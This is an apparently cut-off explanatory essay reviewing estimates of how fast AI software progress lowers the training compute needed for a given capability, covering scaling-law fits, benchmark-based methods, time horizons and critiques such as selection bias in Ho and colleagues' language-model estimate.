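# Evidence that AI software progress runs at several-fold per year

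## What a several-fold yearly rate of software progress means

AI software progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability. It comes from better algorithms, training data and training methods. Better chips don't count, because they lower the price of each operation rather than the number of operations needed. Hernandez and Brown (2020) introduced the usual way of measuring this progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained a series of image classifiers until each one matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks, and found that by 2019 this took 44 times fewer operations than in 2012, a fall of about 1.7× a year.

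The usual claim for language models, "several times a year", is much stronger. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, wrote in his February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the training compute needed for the same capability "declines several times — possibly even ten times or more" each year. He was deliberately vague because the existing estimates are "incredibly uncertain". His own best guess is around 10× a year, but he declined to assert any particular number.

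The rate of software progress matters for forecasting whether AI that speeds up AI research could keep progress accelerating without extra chips or staff. Tadepalli (2026) models this question in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer. The rate also affects how long governments can regulate AI by training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that as models need less compute to train, regulators have to lower their thresholds, and small clusters that nobody monitors can eventually train dangerous models.

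### Capability plotted against compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. Hernandez and Brown calculated training compute by multiplying the operations per training image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes until the model hit the target. Software can lower any of these. EfficientNet, the most efficient network in their comparison, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, which gives the 44-fold reduction in compute. The largest training runs today have likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

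Models improve fairly regularly with more compute, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this pattern. For language models, researchers usually measure error by the loss, which is high when the model predicts the next piece of text badly. Over several orders of magnitude of compute, the loss follows a power law, L = a·C^(−α), where C is training compute and a and α are fitted constants. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by the same number, slightly below one. Hernandez and Brown saw that scaling laws could be used to measure software progress, because researchers can extend the formula for an old kind of model to estimate how much compute it would have needed to match a new one, without training it at that scale.

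The standard picture plots capability against training compute, with each step on the horizontal compute axis representing a factor of ten. Models that share one recipe and differ only in compute lie on a rising line. A better recipe produces a second line to the left of the first, because reaching the same capability takes less compute. The horizontal distance between the lines, expressed as a factor, is the compute efficiency gain. (Some papers call this the "compute-equivalent gain", a term that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits to Davidson and colleagues.) If the new recipe reaches with 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 3 × 10²⁴, the gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so the new run has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to the old recipe.

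One can also read the shift vertically: for a fixed compute budget, capability goes up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the leftward reading the access effect, because more people can afford a given performance, and the upward reading the performance effect, because everyone gets more from the same budget. The two readings describe one shift but come in different units, and converting between them takes a further number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the line as

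capability = k · ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is the slope and b stands for the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb, capability at a fixed budget rises by Δb, and the compute for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on some capability scale, and that a year of software progress adds 5 points with compute held fixed. The software progress is then equivalent to half of a tenfold increase in compute on a log scale, which is 10^0.5, or about 3.2×. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points, the same software progress would be equivalent to 10×. An error in estimating how many points compute adds therefore causes an error in the estimated yearly rate of software progress.

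All this assumes that the lines are parallel. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state that software and compute combine as a simple product only if the gain is the same at every scale. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report gains that depend on scale, which means the lines change slope.

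### Converting between units

Papers report this kind of rate in at least four ways. One is the factor g by which the compute requirement falls each year. If g is constant, a capability that requires F₀ of compute today requires F₀/gᵗ after t years. Setting gᵗ equal to 2 gives the second, the halving time, which is 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. The third is the number of orders of magnitude a year, which is the base-10 logarithm of g. The fourth is the rate in log points, which is the natural logarithm of g and is the form economists prefer.

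| Yearly factor g | Halving time (months) | Orders of magnitude a year | Log points a year | Share of compute still needed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 3× | 7.6 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 33% |
| 4× | 6.0 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 25% |
| 10× | 3.6 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 60× | 2.0 | 1.78 | 4.09 | 1.7% |

Effective compute doubles in the same time that the compute requirement halves. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) finds that effective compute doubles every 8.95 months, or grows about 2.5× a year. The commonly cited figure of 3× a year for language models is rounded. Epoch AI's summary of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a halving time of roughly 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14), which is 2.8× a year (about 1.8× to 5.3×). Tadepalli uses the less rounded value of 8.4 months, expressed as 0.99 log points,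 which is 2.7× a year. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) obtains 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, and rounds it up to 60×.

Halving times make disagreement among the high estimates look small. Going from 2× to 3× a year shortens the halving time by more than four months, but going from 10× to 60× shortens it by only about a month and a half.

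If a capability requires 10²⁵ FLOP today, then at 3× a year it will require 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two and 3.7 × 10²³ after three. At 10× a year, it will require 10²⁴, 10²³ and 10²². The two requirements differ by a factor of about three after one year, which is easily within the error of a compute estimate, but by a factor of 37 after three years. A developer with a hundredth of the compute required today would have to wait a little over four years at the slower rate and two at the faster one.

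If the same factors apply, a fixed budget of 10²⁵ FLOP would after three years be equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's software if software improves 3× a year, and to 10²⁸ FLOP if it improves 10× a year. Budgets have also been growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020 (a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year). Growth in compute and growth in software multiply, so effective compute at the frontier would rise 15× a year with software improving at 3× a year, and 50× a year with software improving at 10×.

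### Quantities that people confuse with this rate

Software progress can reduce the compute needed to train a model without reducing the compute needed to run it, or the reverse. Hernandez and Brown measured training because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about what those systems cost to run. In Tadepalli's model, copies of an AI do the research, so he needs to know how much work a unit of running compute yields. He therefore takes the rate that his 45% refers to mainly from falling running costs, with training estimates as a cross-check. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may reach a score with less training compute by using more compute on each answer. Scher scores such models at their highest effort setting and grants that this makes recent models look more efficient to train.

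Progress measured in dollars can also be mistaken for software progress alone. The curves in the paper by Pilz and colleagues have money on the horizontal axis, so they combine better software with cheaper hardware. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Combined with a software rate of 3×, that would reduce the cost of training by about 4.5× a year. Other factors can also lower the cost. Hernandez and Brown cite a contest in which the price of training a classifier to a fixed accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, which they attribute partly to cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the chips.

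The distinction between catch-up progress and frontier progress causes more confusion, because both are called algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much further software improvements take the most capable models for a given growth in compute. As Scher explains, release dates, test scores and compute estimates are enough to measure catch-up progress. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating what the old software would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it. If someone had done that larger run, comparing it with later models would measure catch-up progress.

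There are reasons to expect software progress to run at different rates for catching up to existing capabilities and for extending the frontier. Catch-up is faster because developers can train a smaller model on a strong model's outputs (distillation), and because knowing that a capability is attainable draws imitators. But extra compute may improve models less and less at the frontier, in which case an algorithm that avoids the need for it would count as an especially large gain. Distillation can speed up catch-up without advancing the frontier. In an example from Ho's essay, the largest model so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach capabilities below that model's level, but it does not let anyone use another 10²⁵ FLOP to go beyond it, so effective compute is no longer a good description of the progress. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) still use the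 concept in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, but they acknowledge that it merges the two kinds of progress and that software may reduce the compute needed for old capabilities faster than it extends the frontier. A forecaster who takes 10× from a study of catch-up and applies it to the next frontier model is assuming that the figure holds at the frontier, which the study did not test.

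The factor can also be ambiguous for the same pair of recipes. In an earlier essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Ho asks whether to scale the methods of 2020 up until they match those of 2024, or scale the methods of 2024 down until they match those of 2020. Both approaches give the same factor if the lines are parallel. Otherwise the factors can differ, and Ho knew of little reliable experimental evidence on the size of the difference.

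"Software" is broader than "algorithms". Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. Strictly, algorithmic progress covers only architectures, optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training) and training recipes, but many papers use the term for the broader category. Studies also differ in how much of training they cover. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers only pre-training, the first large run on general text, while Scher includes gains from the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and reason. Some improvements may not be expressible as efficiency gains at all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post whose author disbelieves the exponential claims, gives training on human feedback and the handling of several media as examples.

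### Why nobody can read the rate off directly

An estimate from existing models needs each model's training compute, some measure of its capability, and its release date. Only the date is usually easy to get. Developers often do not disclose training compute, and the missing data can distort a trend. For example, Scher left OpenAI's o1 out of his data because it lacked a good compute estimate. It would have been the first model in the performance tier of xAI's Grok 3, and it plausibly used less compute than Grok 3, so starting from o1 would have made the measured fall in training compute for that tier less steep.

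Capability is also hard to track over long periods because tests become too easy. Hernandez and Brown noted that machines took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, 7 years on the ImageNet image collection and 9 months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. A test that is useful for only months cannot show a trend over a decade. The measured rate also depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Ho's 2024 essay recounts that in image classification, the halving time can vary by an order of magnitude with the target accuracy. The AlexNet figure also depends on the target. The original network had 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a gain of 30× instead of 44×.

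Even with complete records, it would be hard to separate the effects of compute and software because they improved together. A new frontier model typically has more compute and newer software than its predecessor, and its score reflects both. Epoch AI's capabilities index, a scale that combines many tests, has risen at the frontier by 14 points a year since September 2024, and training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The share of the gain due to software depends on the slope, meaning the number of points that ten times more compute adds. The slopes used here are invented for illustration. If the slope is 10 points, compute accounts for 7 of the 14 points and software for the other 7, which makes software progress 5× a year. If it is 15 points, software accounts for only 3.5 points and progresses at 1.7× a year. At 7 points, the rate is 20×. All three slopes fit the two trends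 equally well, so choosing among them requires separate evidence. Ho and colleagues looked for it in families of models that share one recipe and differ in training compute.

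## Estimates from scaling laws with a time term

The oldest estimates of software progress in neural networks concern image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 popular open-source networks, mostly with a standard software library's suggested settings, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy (the right label among the first five guesses for 79.1% of images). GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet 44 times less. The 44-fold reduction took seven years, so the compute needed halved about every 16 months. That is a gain of 1.68× a year, a figure that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since used.

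Even with this direct method, the measured gain depends on the researchers' choice of training schedule and task. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to a network, usually falls during training. Hernandez and Brown first lowered it in steps, and many networks matched AlexNet at exactly the 31st pass through the data, when the rate dropped tenfold. When they lowered the rate smoothly instead, the networks matched AlexNet sooner, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4, although final accuracy hardly changed. AlexNet kept its original steps. In English-to-French translation, they found that a 2017 system matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a gain of almost 4× a year.

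Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected to measuring progress against a single target. Old networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so progress looks slow. They might need an almost unlimited amount to match today's best, so a hard target makes progress look very fast. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a formula to the published ImageNet results of more than a hundred networks. Accuracy in the formula depends on effective compute and effective data, and the logarithm of effective compute is

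α₁ + α_year · (year − 2012) + α_compute · ln(compute).

Publishing a year later has the same effect on accuracy as multiplying compute by exp(α_year/α_compute). The fitted coefficients are 0.159 and 0.154, which imply about 2.8× a year. The headline result is a halving time of nine months, or 2.5× a year. These rates differ slightly because the estimates have skewed distributions, and the typical value of a ratio need not equal the ratio of the typical values. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, or 8× to 1.4× a year.

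### The formula for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to text. They collected about 400 models from more than 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 of the models, they had the data the formula requires: publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), size of the training data, and a score on at least one of three standard texts. These texts are WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The models date from 2012 to 2023 and span eight orders of magnitude in compute. They used at most three models per paper to stop a few papers from dominating, and left out distilled models, which they expected to scale differently.

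They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second and third terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data, respectively. A, B, α and β are constants to estimate.

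Nothing in this law changes with time. Ho and colleagues added time by replacing N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀)).

Better software, in other words, has the same effect as a larger model or more data. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

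L = E + (A/N^α) · exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀)),

where α_year = α · α′ and β_year = β · β′. The data supply L, N, D and Y for each model, and a fitting procedure looks for the constants that best reproduce the losses. Dividing α_year by α and β_year by β then recovers the two growth rates, α′ and β′. Since training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two, and the halving time in years is

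T = ln 2 / (α′ + β′).

The version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 gives the estimates needed for these steps. For model size, α is 0.083 and α_year is −0.001, so α′ is about −0.01. For data, β is 0.030 and β_year is 0.038, so β′ is about 1.27. The sum is roughly 1.25 log points a year, which is 3.5× a year and a halving time of 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the data and reported the median halving time, 6.1 months.

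The split these numbers give between data and parameters is unreliable. Taken literally, it means that models became much better at using data and no better at using parameters, the reverse of what Erdil and Besiroglu found for images, where nearly all the progress was in the use of compute. But in the resamplings, whenever one of the two time coefficients was high, the other was low. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters, while the total for compute stayed much more stable.

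### How much the choice of formula matters

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula. Some allowed each test text its own constants, and others let the exponents change over time. They compared the variants by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing loss. Their preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out losses. One other variant did slightly better but was more complicated and gave a separate rate for each text. Variants with changing exponents did almost as well, so a good fit is weak evidence that software progress is a steady exponential.

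The preferred variant omits E because the data were insufficient to estimate it precisely. Including E changes the halving time only from 6.1 to 5.4 months. The definition of D makes a bigger difference. Ho and colleagues used the size of the dataset, but some developers train on the same text many times. Counting every token a model processes, including repeats, gives a halving time of 3.0 months. Also assuming a single pass wherever a paper doesn't report the number of passes reduces it to 1.7 months, with an interval so wide that the estimated progress is no longer statistically significant. Ho and colleagues distrust this definition because repeating text improves a model less each time. When they accounted for that, they got 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how they treated the missing pass counts.

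They also checked the result without fitting a formula, by looking for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later model, halved every 16.6 months. These rates, about 2.0× and 1.7× a year, are well below the main result, although each is based on a handful of models.

The central estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000× over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×, but Ho and colleagues point out that such a pair is unlikely because early researchers did not train with enormous amounts of compute. They also warn that some innovations help only large models, so the total does not mean that a tiny modern model could match a huge old one. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and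 they attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to scale.

### From "5 to 14 months" to "2 to 22 months"

People quote the result with different error bars, partly because Ho and colleagues published several. They gave one estimate from their preferred variant and another that pooled many variants, and they revised both between the March 2024 preprint and the conference version.

| Estimate | Median halving time (months) | 95% interval (months) | The same interval as a yearly factor |
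|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred variant | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Preprint, pooled variants | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 1.6× to 256× |
| Conference version, preferred variant | 6.1 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 1.8× to 32× |
| Conference version, pooled variants | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 1.4× to about 10,000× |

The preprint's headline range, "5 to 14 months", is the interval for the preferred variant. The abstract of the conference version switches to the pooled estimate and a 90% interval, giving "2 to 22 months". Much of the apparent widening therefore comes from quoting a different estimate, but some of it is real, as the table shows. Ho and colleagues rechecked their data, corrected errors, and changed the pooling. The preprint pooled the ten variants that predicted best, while the conference version pools across the different formulas, which gives disagreement among formulas more weight.

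In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho lists the study at 3× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 64×, and explains that updated data made the interval wider than in the original paper. These are the same 22 and 2 months converted into yearly factors (although the essay labels the interval 95%, not 90%), so the uncertainty did not grow a third time. The upper end also depends heavily on rounding. Before rounding, the fast end of the 90% interval is 1.7 months, which would be about 130× a year. Ho and colleagues doubt the very short halving times and report them for transparency. Ho also mentions that Parker Whitfill, another researcher, found a bug in the study's code, which "didn't change the numbers very much".

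Progress at 1.5× a year would have very different consequences from progress at 64×, so the width of the interval is reason enough not to rely on the 3× figure. The interval also accounts only for noise in the data and the choice among similar formulas, so it leaves out any error that all the formulas share.

### Separating time from compute

As with test scores, the split between compute and software depends on how much extra compute helps, which the exponents describe here. Suppose, to simplify, that there is a single exponent α for compute, that compute grows by g log points a year and software by r, and that the logarithm of the loss falls by s a year. Then s = α(g + r), and so

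r = s/α − g.

The trends over time are enough to estimate s and g, but estimating α requires models that were unusually large or small for their year. Ho and colleagues list this problem among their limitations.

Small errors in α greatly change the estimate of software progress. Suppose compute doubles every six months, as it did over the period studied, and software really progresses at 3× a year. An estimate of α that is 20% too low would then give software progress of 5.6× a year, and one that is 20% too high would give 2.0×.

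*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this method to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. This remainder includes everything that improved over the years apart from compute. For example, language models came to read longer stretches of text at once, which makes the next word easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this alone could have reduced the loss by 10 to 60% of the amount that algorithmic progress did. Longer contexts may count as software progress, but other changes have more to do with the test. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered a model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change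 would count as nearly four years of progress.

Ho and colleagues expect such effects to be small in their data, since most of the models had trained on the benchmark's training text. They repeated the fit on those models alone, about 85% of the total, and got a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the original 6.1. This check addresses the worry about Wikipedia fairly well, but not the correlation between time and compute. The formula itself also has a problem, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats it as settled that the gains from new algorithms have depended heavily on scale.

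### Developers choose how much compute to use

We could determine α from models that are unusually large or small for their year if their size were unrelated to the quality of their software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the two are probably related. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good software, which is plainly false. Developers also learn something about how good their algorithms are from smaller experiments before they decide how much compute and data to use.

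These estimates can be wrong if some developers have better software than others. In an invented example, two developers each train a model every year. Each year, software becomes twice as efficient and both developers double their training data. The first developer always has software twice as good as the second's but uses a tenth as much data, so the second has five times more effective data. Someone who assumes that both have the same software will attribute the benefit of five times more effective data to ten times more actual data, and so underestimate how much data helps. They will then credit too much of the yearly improvement to software, and estimate software progress at 3.6× a year when the true rate is 2×. If the developer with better software had ten times more data instead, the same calculation would give about 1.5×.

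Whitfill proves the general version for a simplified formula with data as the only input. The estimate of software progress is too low if developers with better software use more data than others in the same year, and too high if they use less. The proof requires that datasets grow over time, that more data helps, that software improves, and that the link between good software and small datasets is not too strong.

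Better algorithms could plausibly go with either larger or smaller datasets. Companies with the largest datasets may also employ the best engineers. But Whitfill imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best model. If Anthropic cares only about winning, and its algorithms are good enough to win with a modest dataset, it has no reason to use a larger one. One could add that a winning company also attracts money for larger training runs, which pushes the other way. Whitfill does not claim to know which effect is stronger.

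To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses for the actual years and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true growth rate of software at 45% a year, roughly half of what they had found, and varied software quality across models. When the correlation between software quality and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, the usual method produced an estimate of 16.5% a year. When the correlation was −0.5, the estimate was 93%. These are continuous growth rates, so a true factor of about 1.6× a year would be estimated as 1.2× in the first case and 2.5× in the second. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact sizes too seriously, because they depend on how much he let software quality vary.

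His most striking estimate is that Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models may overstate software progress by around a factor of nine. In experiments that vary the amount of data and hold the software fixed, so that selection cannot distort the result, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress as β_year divided by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the rate about nine times smaller. This reduction applies to the growth rate in log points, not the yearly multiple, so 3× a year would become about 1.13×, and a halving time of eight months would become six years.

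If that were right, this study would give almost no support to the claim that software progress runs at several-fold a year. But the calculation is fragile, and Whitfill calls it "very much a first-pass argument". It changes β but not β_year, although by his own algebra the same selection bias would have inflated both. Correcting both leads to an absurd result. With the conference version's estimates and a β of 0.37, his simplified formula implies that software got worse over time if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew far faster than that. So 0.37 cannot simply replace the fitted value.

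There are other possible explanations for the gap between the two exponents. Ho and colleagues suggest that most of their models fall within a range of compute where the competing scaling laws look alike, which makes the exponents hard to tell apart. The gap could also arise because their preferred formula leaves out E, the floor that the loss approaches. The experimental exponent describes how quickly the loss falls towards that floor, and the same curve would seem to fall more slowly in a formula without one. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding E barely changed the exponents. But E came out close to zero in that fit for the largest of the three texts, so the check does little to rule the explanation out.

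The ninefold figure is therefore poor evidence for a rate of 1.13× a year. The argument about selection does not depend on that figure, and it means the study's central estimate could be much too high or much too low. Ho concedes in his essay for Epoch AI that the assumption of equal software is clearly false and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". A larger sample of models would not answer it, because the sample would carry the same bias. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their software.

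## Estimates from benchmark scores and training compute

How well a model predicts Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to how well it writes code or solves problems. The 2024 study of language models also left out any gains from post-training, the training that follows the first large run. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, come closer to measuring what people want from a model, and their scores can reflect improvements at any stage of training.

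A single benchmark distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

### Joining many tests into one scale

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that each model m has a capability C_m, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is then

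score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. A fitting procedure searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual scores.

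Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. But two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. To keep these links strong, Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale has no natural units, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same method with different units.)

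The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the method did not build in this steady rise. The rate changed little when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, with 95% of the resulting rates between 0.43 and 0.64. One number cannot describe a model completely, however. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

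### One dataset, several answers

To separate software from compute, Ho and colleagues used the line introduced earlier, capability = k · ln(F) + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from four models in each of Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Models in a family share a recipe, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

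The three model families give different values of k, and so different estimates of software progress: 5× a year from Llama, 4× from Llama 2 and 20× from Llama 3.1. A lower k gives a higher estimate, as a lower α did in the formula r = s/α − g. With k in place of α, capability rising 0.55 units a year and compute growing 5× a year, a k of 0.20 gives about 3× a year and a k of 0.12 gives about 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

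They also tried other methods on the same data.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from Llama families, most compute-efficient models | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| One k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct observation | about 10× | 2× to 400× |

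The first two ranges combine the 95% intervals for the separate families. (In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho starts the first range at 2×.) Those intervals account only for noise in b's rise over time. They leave out the uncertainty in each family's k, which is estimated from four models, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The estimate of 2.7× is probably too low. A line fitted to all the models, regardless of date, is too steep because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better software, so part of the slope reflects software progress rather than compute. Adding release date to the regression is meant to correct this, and it raises the estimate to 20×. But compute and release date rise together, which makes it hard to separate their effects reliably, and Whitfill's objection about selection applies here too.

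Direct observation does not require k. Ho and colleagues grouped models into ten overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide. In each band, they started with the earliest model, picked out each later one that used less compute than any before it, and fitted a line to the falling compute. The resulting rates were 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400× a year. The median, 10×, is a reasonable summary, but a single pair of models can badly distort a result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a rate of 5¹²×, or about 244 million×.

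The methods also measure different things. Direct observation measures catch-up progress, while the main estimate follows the most capable models at each date, which is closer to frontier progress. The main estimate does assume that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Direct observation should give the higher number, and it does, but the estimates are too noisy to tell whether this difference is the reason.

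The main method is the best designed of these because it estimates k from models with the same recipe. But all three model families come from Meta, so using their k for everyone assumes that extra compute helps OpenAI's or Google's models as much as it helps Meta's.

### The same calculation with time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) replaces the capability scale with time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

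Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon is a power law in effective compute. If g_Y, g_C and g_A are the yearly growth rates of the horizon, training compute and software in log points, then

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A), and so g_A = g_Y/γ − g_C.

Here γ corresponds to k. They estimated it at about 0.454 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so ten times more compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. Their estimate of software progress is 1.265 log points a year, or 3.5×, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Epoch AI's list of estimates rounds this to 3×, with a range of 2× to 40×.

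The evidence for γ is thin. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They tested the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the extra compute went only into more parameters, whereas most developers probably increase both parameters and data. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by calculating how much compute each model would have needed with the best balance of the two. The points then fell closer to a straight line, but there was still some sign that extra compute helps the largest models less. If so, γ is lower at the frontier, and software has contributed more than the estimate implies.

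The estimate also depends on the years chosen. METR's updated figures, which Tadepalli uses, put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. With γ at 0.454 and compute growing 4.5× a year, the longer doubling time implies software progress of about 3.8× a year and the shorter one about 16×. Tadepalli takes software's 46% share of the growth in time horizons from Whitfill and colleagues and applies it to the faster trend. The same formula would put the share nearer 65% if compute growth did not speed up as well.

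The closeness of 3.5× to the 6× from the Rosetta Stone scale is less reassuring than it looks, because two differences between the estimates largely cancel. The first is that Whitfill and colleagues attribute less progress to compute than Ho and colleagues do, which raises their estimate of software progress. Ho and colleagues found that one unit on their scale corresponds to a horizon about 40 times longer. By that conversion, their average k is equivalent to a γ of about 0.62, while Llama 3.1's k is equivalent to 0.44, almost the value that Whitfill and colleagues used. The second difference is that Whitfill and colleagues explain a slower trend, which lowers their estimate. Their trend is slower because their data go back to 2019, while those of Ho and colleagues mostly start in 2023.

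Progress may really have sped up between the two periods. Ho and colleagues found that capability began rising roughly twice as fast around April 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They treat this finding as tentative because their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used far more models but only one main benchmark. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Most of the models are open ones from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They calculated training compute as 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and fitted

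logit(y) = β₀ + β_c · log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε.

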